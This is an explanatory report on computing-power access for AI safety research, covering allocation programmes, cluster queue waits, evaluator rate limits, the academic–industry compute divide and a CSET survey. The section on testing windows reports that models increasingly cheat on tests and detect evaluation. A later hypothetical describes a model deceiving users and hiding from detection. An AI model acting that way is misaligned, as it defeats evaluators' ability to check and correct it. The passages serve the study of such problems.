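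Researchers who submit a weak application may have to wait for another round. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives an example of a weak request, for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The request cited earlier projects that had used about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but didn't explain how those figures related to the total. The paper's example of a good answer multiplies the measured time of one training run by the number of runs planned for each task.

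Computing needs are hard to estimate for exploratory work, because researchers learn what they need as they go. Gil and Jha suggest that national facilities approve research themes instead of detailed plans. NAIRR partly addresses the problem with start-up allocations, which give researchers access to one system for up to three months and are decided within two weeks. Applicants can use them to measure their needs before making a full request.

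EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, can approve some requests much faster. Under its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, small companies and startups get a decision within four working days on requests for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, worth $225,000 at Nebius's price. It decides on small test projects within two working days, after checking only eligibility and technical fit. For its AI-for-science call, it sets a maximum of one month from each cut-off date to access, though applicants who just miss a date also have to wait for the next one. A small safety lab that is legally a company might qualify for the four-day route, while a university group doing the same experiments might not.

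There is less information about how long purchases take. The forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* lists university rules on purchasing, hiring and engineers' pay among the obstacles for safety groups, but gives no durations. Large facilities can take years. Mint reports that the fundraising campaign for the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur's planned facility runs until March 2029, so some current students may graduate before the machines arrive.

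Renters have also faced waiting lists. In the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the new capacity months ahead, so a lab without a reservation had to wait or compete for whatever was available at short notice.

### Time spent running machines

Access to a machine also takes staff time. According to the forum post, safety groups spend many hours managing small numbers of servers and set up their software again each time they switch systems. Gil and Jha found that many academics never try the national facilities because learning to use them doesn't seem worth the effort. Graduate students who maintain their group's own machines learn little that helps their careers.

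If a student spends five hours a week on maintenance for 48 weeks, that is 240 hours a year. That time is worth $4,800 at the student's pay of $20 an hour, or $36,000 at $150 an hour, and that money could rent a good deal of computing.

Gil and Jha point out that much of this time is the same for large and small projects. Suppose an application and the setup take 20 hours of a staff researcher's time, worth $3,000. That is about 1% of the value of 50,000 GPU-hours, but more than the $2,250 it would cost to rent 500. A small project should usually rent if it can, even when free computing time is available.

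### Measured waits on shared clusters

On a shared cluster, a researcher submits a job, stating how many GPUs and hours it needs, and a program called a scheduler starts it when enough GPUs are free. Several studies have measured the wait. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers 7,399 jobs on a university cluster. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) covers Jean Zay, one of France's largest public supercomputers. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) covers a research computing center, and *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) covers that of France's institute for nuclear and particle physics.

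| Facility | Period | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster with 319 GPUs (Sheinberg and colleagues) | Ten days in fall 2024 | Median of almost 2 hours for one GPU, 2 days for several |
| Jean Zay's H100s (Garénaux and Bodin) | A week in October 2025 | 37% of jobs started within 45 seconds, leaving out large batches |
| Research center, machine-learning jobs (*Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*) | Published 2024 | Median of 11 seconds, average of 1.84 hours |
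| Physics center, all jobs (*IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*) | 2024 | Half under 17 seconds, average of 44 minutes |

Many jobs start almost immediately, even on Jean Zay's H100s, which were more than 90% occupied on average. This is good evidence that academics don't always wait days for a GPU. Average waits are much longer than median waits because a minority of jobs wait a very long time.

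Requests for several GPUs are one reason for long waits. Single-GPU jobs made up 95% of jobs on the university cluster, and Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the two-day median wait for larger requests may push people toward small ones. Similarly, one respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that waits could reach "2 to 3 days", and another said they were much longer around deadlines. A safety researcher who studies a model with 8 billion weights can usually join the shorter queue, but one who needs ten A100s to hold a model with 400 billion weights has to join the longer one.

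Large batches are the other main reason. Garénaux and Bodin looked for bursts, meaning groups of same-sized jobs that one user submitted within five minutes. Fewer than 150 bursts of more than 100 jobs each accounted for over half of all jobs. Within a large burst, a job's wait usually rose steadily with its position. Safety researchers create bursts when they fine-tune a model 100 times with different settings. The first results may arrive within minutes, but the researcher can't finish the comparison until the last job has run.

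Some of the waiting is avoidable. On the university cluster, jobs used only 29% of the GPUs' computing capacity on average, because the scheduler reserved a whole GPU for each job even if the job barely used it. Half of the single-GPU jobs used less than 5% of their GPU. Only about a fifth of users' time requests were within a factor of two of the actual running time. Requesting too much time makes a job harder to schedule, and requesting too little means it is stopped before it finishes. About a third of all jobs hit their time limit, although some users let this happen deliberately. Users who hadn't saved their progress would have had to queue again.

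*DeepShare* (2026) describes a similar problem on another university cluster, with 219 GPUs and fixed monthly quotas for 12 groups. A group could use up its quota in one busy spell and then have to wait while other groups' GPUs sat idle. Average use over one week was 19.8%.

### Overstretched national facilities

Queue statistics include only people who already have access. Someone whose application fails never joins the queue, so a facility can have short waits and still turn away most of the demand.

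In 2026, Australia's two main research computing centers, Pawsey and the National Computational Infrastructure (NCI), told a parliamentary committee that demand was about three times their capacity. NCI's director, Andrew Rohl, said it had 120 next-generation GPUs, compared with 1,500 at a new center in Singapore and 8,500 that South Korea had just bought for research. Pawsey's supercomputer, Setonix, has support only until 2028, and the government hasn't funded a replacement, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced*. Pawsey's chief executive, Mark Stickells, said a new machine would cost four to five times as much as Setonix, partly because the AI boom had raised the price of components.

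Both centers were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The article doesn't explain how they measured demand. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that the pressure is pushing Australian academics to private facilities that may not suit their work. The parliamentary committee recommended that data-center companies reserve some capacity for local researchers. Stickells supported this as an addition to public machines but warned against relying on it alone.

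Mint reported that Indian universities had complained about unpredictable access to government GPUs. Average waits don't reflect the burden of this unpredictability. Suppose one queue always takes two days, while another takes no time nine times out of ten and 20 days the tenth time. Both average two days, but a student with a deadline can safely submit two days ahead to the first queue and has to allow 20 days for the second.

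Some Indian universities are trying to use their machines at quieter times. Ram Kumar Kakani of RV University described lending computing power to neighboring institutions late at night, when his own campus is closed. *DeepShare* offers some support for the idea, since researchers submitted far fewer jobs to its cluster at night. Night hours suit long, unattended jobs but don't help someone who wants to test an idea and see the result right away.

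### Rate limits and short testing windows

Evaluators who test unreleased models face delays they can't pay to avoid. Some told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they now had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits how much they can use it. Axios didn't say how many testers it had spoken to, so it isn't clear how common this is.

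A rate limit is a cap on how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period. In the earlier example of 50 tasks with eight attempts each, the agent reads about 2 billion tokens in total. If the limit were 1 million tokens a minute, the test would take at least 34 hours. Five testers sharing the connection equally would each need seven days, which is too long if the company gives them five days.

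If the limit did not count text that the model had recently processed, the same test would use only about 52 million tokens, or less than an hour of the full limit. Even with five testers, the test would take an afternoon. A company could therefore help evaluators a lot by changing what the limit counts, without giving them extra days.

Testing also takes work that a faster connection wouldn't speed up. Evaluators adapt their tests to the new model, read its records and investigate strange results. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to check high and low scores more carefully, in less time.

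### Why late results lose value quickly

A six-month delay takes little away from the value of a result in many sciences, but it matters more in AI, where research moves faster. Gil and Jha write that computational scientists in other fields usually submit to journals without deadlines, while AI researchers depend on conferences with one deadline after another. A student who misses a deadline by a day may have to wait months for the next one.

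Companies also replace the models that safety researchers study. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 leaderboard included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By June 2026, Shi and colleagues were pricing tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude 5. A researcher who waited four months for computing time to study one of the 2025 models, then spent six months on the work, would have described a model that many users had already left. If the company had withdrawn it, other researchers couldn't check the results. Anthropic lets some researchers use certain retired models, which partly solves the problem.

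Delay can also prolong a mistaken belief. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text. Researchers first credited much of its success to the particular way it learned to match the two. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the delay encouraged the field to settle on one approach too early, and that cheaper training would let more small groups run such checks.

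Some late results keep their value. An explanation of how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards may apply to later models too, and a company can't withdraw an open-weight model that researchers have already downloaded. Late results lose the most value when the tests were meant to inform a particular release.

### The case for queues

When computing power is sold, it goes to whoever can pay the most, but queues and application rounds can allocate it by merit or need. NAIRR's reviewers ask whether a project is feasible, whether the team is ready, and whether the project needs the resources it requests. A student with a good idea but no money can't rent GPUs but has some chance of getting GPU time from NAIRR.

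Schedulers can also protect small users from large ones. Jean Zay uses a fair-share rule, which lowers the priority of people who have recently used a lot of computing. Past use loses half its weight every 14 days. Garénaux and Bodin think the long waits within bursts come from a separate limit on bulk submissions, because the delays appear and disappear much faster than they would under the fair-share rule. In each part of the machine, 80% of users accounted for less than 10% of the total waiting time. Cloud companies that ration GPUs, by contrast, tend to put their largest customers first.

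Judging merit has its own drawbacks. Reviewers need time, which is one reason a NAIRR decision can take three months, while EuroHPC JU's quickest checks take two days. Reviewers also consider a team's experience, which helps established groups, and computing staff have to guess which projects will be ready to start. A queue only partly removes the advantage of wealth, because a lab with money can rent a machine when the queue gets long, while a group without money has to wait.

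A researcher who can't pay is better off waiting two days for a GPU than never getting one. Facilities could reduce the harm to people with deadlines without selling places in the queue. Gil and Jha describe AI groups that pool their machines and give priority to whichever area has a conference deadline coming up. Safety groups could make a similar arrangement for the days before a model's release, although they would need the company to tell them the date.

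## Research that goes undone, and whether computing power is the reason

Researchers who can't get enough computing power sometimes drop the research altogether. The argument for treating this as a public problem is that some important questions about AI safety take a great deal of computing power to answer, researchers outside the large companies don't have it, and smaller models and other people's results can't take its place. On this view, some questions go unanswered, or only the companies that build the models answer them. This also harms the public, which has to live with systems that fewer independent people have checked.

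Any of these steps could be wrong. The argument also assumes that computing power is the binding constraint, meaning the one shortage whose relief would let more research be done. If every project takes 2,000 GPU-hours and three months of one person's time, a lab with two researchers and 10,000 GPU-hours a year can staff eight projects but run only five, so computing power is the constraint. If a donor doubles its GPU-hours, the lab has enough for ten projects but can still staff only eight, so any further GPUs would sit idle. Real labs have more room to adjust, since researchers can often redesign experiments to use less computing power.

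It isn't obvious in advance whether a shortage of computing power or of people will limit a project. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days, and the median paper in their sample used four GPUs. Renting four H100s continuously for 123 days at Nebius's October price would cost about $53,000, and paying four doctoral students $40,000 a year each for the same period would cost about $54,000. Both figures are probably too high, because few people work on one project full-time and few GPUs run around the clock.

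### Large-scale research moves into companies

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) attributed a growing gap between large technology firms and less prestigious universities to access to computing power, and called this gap the "compute divide". They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at the main AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) took off unexpectedly.

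In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a dataset of about 650 notable models and examined the quarter that had used the most computing power for their time. Academic labs' share of these large models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built about 81% of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

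The gap has not closed since. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI found no notable model from academia in 2024, and that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that," Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organization FAR.AI, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

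These numbers are evidence that outsiders lack computing power on the largest scale, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders do less research. Academics' share of large models would fall even if they built as many as before, as long as companies built many more. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at about 1.2 million papers published between 2012 and 2021 in 25 areas of machine learning. In areas where abstracts increasingly used words such as "GPU" and "large-scale", the share of papers by purely academic teams tended to fall. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that academics may simply be interested in a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing power.

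### Academics study models that companies build

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics were turning to models that companies had trained and released, such as BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the number of papers studying BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3% of that year's papers.

The later study by Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now dominate the field, grew from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Universities produced about three-quarters of them, with 4,851 papers credited to universities and 1,425 to companies. These counts add up to more than the 5,889 accepted papers, apparently because they include submissions that one conference rejected or the writers withdrew. The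 average university in the sample published 7.9 papers and the average company 8.7.

Academics could publish this much because most of the work did not involve building a model from scratch. About 49% of the papers dealt with running models, 36% with adapting finished ones, and 13% with pre-training. The most common models were from Meta's Llama family, whose weights anyone can download. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs.

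The findings of Besiroglu and colleagues and Hao and colleagues are compatible. Academics build few of the largest models but write most of the papers about them. Hao and colleagues' finding needs some caution, because they assigned each paper to its senior author's institution. A paper with an academic senior author therefore counts as academic even if a co-author at a company supplied the GPUs.

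Having more GPUs seems to increase a paper's influence only slightly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful reported hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported GPU capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, the researchers found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Hao and colleagues also found that accepted and rejected submissions to one conference had used very similar amounts of hardware.

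These results weaken the idea that a researcher with four GPUs can't do work that other people value. They are less useful for judging what the public loses when research goes undone, because citations measure the influence of finished papers. An unrun test of a dangerous ability has no citations, and even a finished one may matter mostly to the company that has to fix the model. The data are also incomplete, since only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs.

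### What smaller models can and can't replace

Some safety work needs little computing power. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning models safer by training them on their own answers, used two H100s for all its reported experiments. Renting two H100s costs $216 a day at Nebius's October price. Benchmark design, theory, and much red-teaming and interpretability work are similarly cheap.

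The forum post *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* takes the opposite view, arguing that academics' limited computing power shuts doctoral students out of many important directions. A more moderate view is that academics can show an idea works on a model with about 7 billion weights, but someone with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it on a larger model. One researcher who took this view called access to computing power a medium-sized problem, but admitted to having regularly dropped ideas for experiments because there weren't enough GPUs to run them.

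The disagreement is over whether findings about small models also hold for large ones. Suppose a researcher trains an 8-billion-weight model to deceive its users and finds a method that detects the deception. The result is useful if larger models deceive in similar ways. But if a larger model can recognize the detection method and hide from it, the small experiment may be falsely reassuring, and the researcher can't find out without testing a larger model.

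Newer open-weight models make this less of a problem than it was. Casper and colleagues estimate that researchers can study most abilities in an open model within about a year of those abilities first appearing in a closed one. Less wealthy groups also sometimes catch up by reproducing a company's result at lower cost or with a smaller model, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) lists several cases.

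Substitution works worst for questions about one particular product, such as whether a company's newest model will help with a cyberattack. Other people's results can help if the company has released the model and testers share full records. Before release, usually only the developer and a few invited evaluators have results to share.

Some safety research needs little computing power, so people without large clusters may still be able to do important work, but that doesn't mean computing power doesn't matter. Transformer reports that some AI company employees say they have little more access to computing power than academics do, so academics who join a company to get GPUs may be disappointed.

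### Studies that researchers narrowed because of cost

Published papers occasionally state what the researchers left out because of cost. Kapoor and colleagues left a $20,000 run of Claude Opus 4.1 on website tasks off the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show how Anthropic's most expensive model of the time handled those tasks.

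The project was well supported, with money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton's AI Lab and API credits from OpenAI. Those credits couldn't pay for a model from Anthropic, which may have made the test harder to afford. Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably have judged that $20,000 was better spent elsewhere, because the most expensive run gave a good balance of accuracy and cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. Their decision shows that cost limited the study, but the loss to the public was probably small.

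Researchers can also afford such a test by waiting for the price to fall. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. But a researcher who waits for a similar cut may end up testing a model that its users have already replaced.

A second case involves a smaller bill. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web and write up what they find. Such an agent may come across a test's answers online while taking the test. They tested one open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions, 6,803 in all. For one of the older sets, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on the web.

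They also wanted to know whether commercial agents had the same problem, but they tested those on only 200 questions and said that the full set would be "prohibitively expensive". Here is what they spent:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, all six sets | $384 |
| Gemini Deep Research | $200 |
| Valyu Deep Research | $35 |
| Step Deep Research | $18 |
| A model to check the results | $221 |
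| Total | $858 |

If the $200 for Google's Gemini agent covered between 100 and 200 questions, each question cost $1 to $2, and running all 6,803 would have cost roughly $6,800 to $13,600. That is about 8 to 16 times the study's total bill of $858, although many funded labs could pay it.

The small sample was enough for the main point. Gemini's agent visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from one medical exam. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is alarming anywhere in the range. But a test on one exam can miss the problem. Valyu's agent found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, but when Wang and colleagues tried 100 questions drawn from PubMed, a database of medical papers that the agent searches, it found leaked answers to at least 65. A team that could afford only the first 100 questions would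 have concluded that Valyu's agent didn't have the problem.

The team concentrated on Tongyi DeepResearch partly because of cost, but also because this open agent records every search and page it reads, while commercial agents return little more than a summary and a list of links. A larger budget would have paid for more questions, but it would not have revealed what the commercial agents did at each step. The team was not a typical small academic group, since several members also work at Alibaba, which makes Tongyi, but it still cut the study to save money.

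Two examples can't show how often this happens, but more than half of the language researchers in the 2021 survey described earlier had been unable to run an important experiment because they lacked computing resources. Most of those experiments probably went unmentioned in published papers. Researchers mention an omission when readers would notice it, such as a model missing from a table, and projects that never began have no paper to mention it in.

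### The Georgetown survey

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gelles and colleagues there asked AI researchers in the United States whether a lack of computing power held them back.

They collected the addresses of 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and of 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. Most responses came in June 2022. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so if they wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

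Respondents thought about the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and rated how important several resources had been to its success. They also said what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled.

| Answer | People and skills | Data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 90% | 51% | 52% |
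| First use of a doubled budget | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The second row is the better evidence, because something can be essential without being scarce. A laboratory can't work without electricity, but few scientists would spend a larger budget on it. Asking people what they would buy next comes closer to finding out what limits their research. The answer still depends on what a doubled budget would buy, and a researcher might hire first because one new colleague costs more than all the GPUs the group needs.

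Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents how often, in the past two years, a shortage of computing power, data or available researchers had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power. They also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of either computing power or researchers, which were about equally common reasons.

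Computing power still mattered to many respondents. About 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they didn't have enough, and 57% had rejected projects for that reason at least occasionally. When asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose computing resources, ahead of data, technical staff or guidelines. The survey is good evidence that computing power was not the main constraint for most respondents, but it doesn't show that they had plenty.

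Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less on their most computation-heavy project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. They were about equally worried that a lack of computing power would limit their contributions over the next decade, though academics more often reported that their needs had grown faster than their access. GPU-hours don't account for chip quality, as Gelles and colleagues point out, and academics may have been using slower chips.

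The exception was researchers who already used a lot of computing power. According to CSET, they worried more about having enough, changed their plans more often because they lacked it, and more often made it their top budget priority. Academics who used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people choose whether to work in areas that need a lot of computing power, and that those who choose to are the most likely to seek out any extra. Free GPUs might therefore go mostly to people who already have many, and widen the gap that governments hope to close. CSET concluded that policymakers should combine programs that supply computing power with efforts to develop talent.

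### What the survey could have missed

Gelles and colleagues sent out their survey in 2022, before ChatGPT and well before anyone spent thousands of dollars running an agent through a benchmark. Over the next two years, the share of accepted papers about foundation models rose from about one in 50 to one in three at the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied. People doing computation-heavy work were a small minority in the survey, and a repeat today might find many more of them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* also suggests this. It found that papers on AI agents and code-writing models were among those that reported the most powerful hardware, and that the typical paper's reported GPU capability rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025.

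This objection is strong for evaluators who test the newest agents. They behave much like the survey's heavy users, although they pay by the token. It is weaker for researchers who study small open-weight models, because that work is probably no harder to run on a few GPUs now than in 2022, and better models of that size are available.

The sample is also a poor match for the safety field. Respondents worked on computer vision, language, robotics and other subjects, and Gelles and colleagues did not report safety researchers separately. Only 17 respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. The academic part of the list covered authors affiliated with US institutions, so independent researchers would have been hard to reach. However, much safety research involves the same small-scale experiments as other AI research, and nothing in the survey suggests that safety researchers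 find skilled colleagues more easily than other AI researchers do.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone who can't get GPUs may switch to a subject that needs few, and then truthfully report that computing power isn't holding them back. One respondent described doing this: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The question about rejected projects would catch some of these decisions, but people may not remember turning down a project they never seriously considered. The shift from building models to studying released ones is what we would expect if many academics had adapted this way.

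Such a switch wasn't necessarily a loss, though. The same respondent also said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in the cheaper areas. Some researchers will have moved to a question that was just as important, and others will have preferred theory or small experiments from the start. A survey would have to ask people what they would have worked on with unlimited GPUs, and their answers would be guesses.

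### Time, people and grantmakers

More recent evidence also points to shortages other than computing power. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics what prevented them from doing research with human participants. On average, they rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by funding and then access to participants. Safety questions such as whether people rely too much on a chatbot's advice need this kind of research, which extra GPUs would do little to help. The survey doesn't show which obstacle matters most to people who run experiments on models.

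Allen and Taufer describe how raising money uses up researchers' time. Overhead payments help universities administer grants but don't cover the effort spent on failed proposals. At the NSF's 19% success rate, a researcher has to write about five proposals for each one that succeeds. Some opportunities also arrive with little warning. The US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI research in science in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks away, which favored institutions that already had teams and staff in place.

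In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of safety research, said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years but lacked people to find and check projects. It estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff, and had extended the deadline for its grantmaker jobs because too few people had applied.

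If this is right, much of the problem for outside researchers is a delay in receiving money that already exists. At $2.72 per GPU-hour, $30 million would rent about 157 machines with eight H100s each for a year. A researcher who has no GPUs because a funder hasn't had time to read an application has a different problem from one whose cloud provider is sold out. Hiring another grantmaker could help the first researcher more than opening another data center.

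One critic doubted the claim and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't fund five organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that the critic said could each use another $10 million. The critic pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to decide on millions of dollars in grants. Coefficient Giving replied that it had already funded many of the same groups. It said other groups wanted to rely less on a single funder, fell below its standard for the best use of money, or were waiting for a review its staff had no time to do.

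The critic has a point about established organizations, because a funder can see without a long investigation that an evaluator with a good record could spend more on tests. But Coefficient Giving has shifted more of its attention to finding founders for projects that nobody has proposed, such as new auditing organizations, and it said that this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The estimate is also part of a recruitment appeal, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to make the shortage sound severe. The claim also describes one very large funder, and a small funder with a fixed budget can run out of money long before it has read all its applications.

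Grantmakers and computing power can both be scarce. A researcher may need a grant to get GPUs, and a grantmaker may hesitate to approve a $40,000 evaluation without someone who can judge whether the price is reasonable. The claim that grantmakers are scarce, like the growth in safety funding described earlier, makes it hard to argue that the field as a whole can't afford computing power. But the money may still reach researchers too late, or in amounts too small to cover the test they want to run.

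### What the public loses

When outside researchers drop a safety test, the company that built the model might run it instead. Besiroglu and colleagues think companies have reasons to do so, because knowing a model's weaknesses makes it easier to improve and sell, but they doubt those reasons are strong enough. Customers can't easily judge AI risks, regulators struggle to write rules for them, and a company that spends months on testing may lose customers to a faster rival. Some harms, such as a decline in trust in what people read online, fall mostly on people who aren't the company's customers.

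Outsiders also tend to be more open about their work. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that introduced new models. About 81% of the purely academic teams published their code, compared with an estimated rate of around 49% for purely corporate teams. The sample is small, and publishing code is different from publishing bad news about a product, but the gap suggests that some knowledge stays inside companies when they do the research.

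Besiroglu and colleagues recommended using public computing power for interpretability and safety, giving researchers controlled access to closed models, and paying independent auditors to check companies' claims. Third-party evaluators such as METR now do some of that checking, so the largest models still get some outside scrutiny, but much of it comes from a few organizations that depend on the companies' cooperation.

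Tests that would benefit the public can go unrun because the labs that would pay for them receive little of the benefit. Economists call a benefit to people who didn't pay for it a positive externality, and markets usually supply too little of anything that produces one. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and has a small chance of revealing a flaw that would save the public $5 million if fixed early. The test is worth paying for if that chance is greater than 0.4%. A small lab that runs it gets a paper and perhaps some recognition, but hardly any of the $5 million. The lab may sensibly decline to run the test even when the public would gain from it.

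Nobody knows these probabilities for real tests, and the saving could be zero if someone else would have found the flaw a week later. The loss also depends on what the researcher does instead. If someone drops a $20,000 agent test and does an equally useful study of a small model, the public loses little or nothing. The public probably loses most when an outsider can't test a particular model in the weeks before its release, because neither a study of another model nor a test of the same one a year later could change the release decision.
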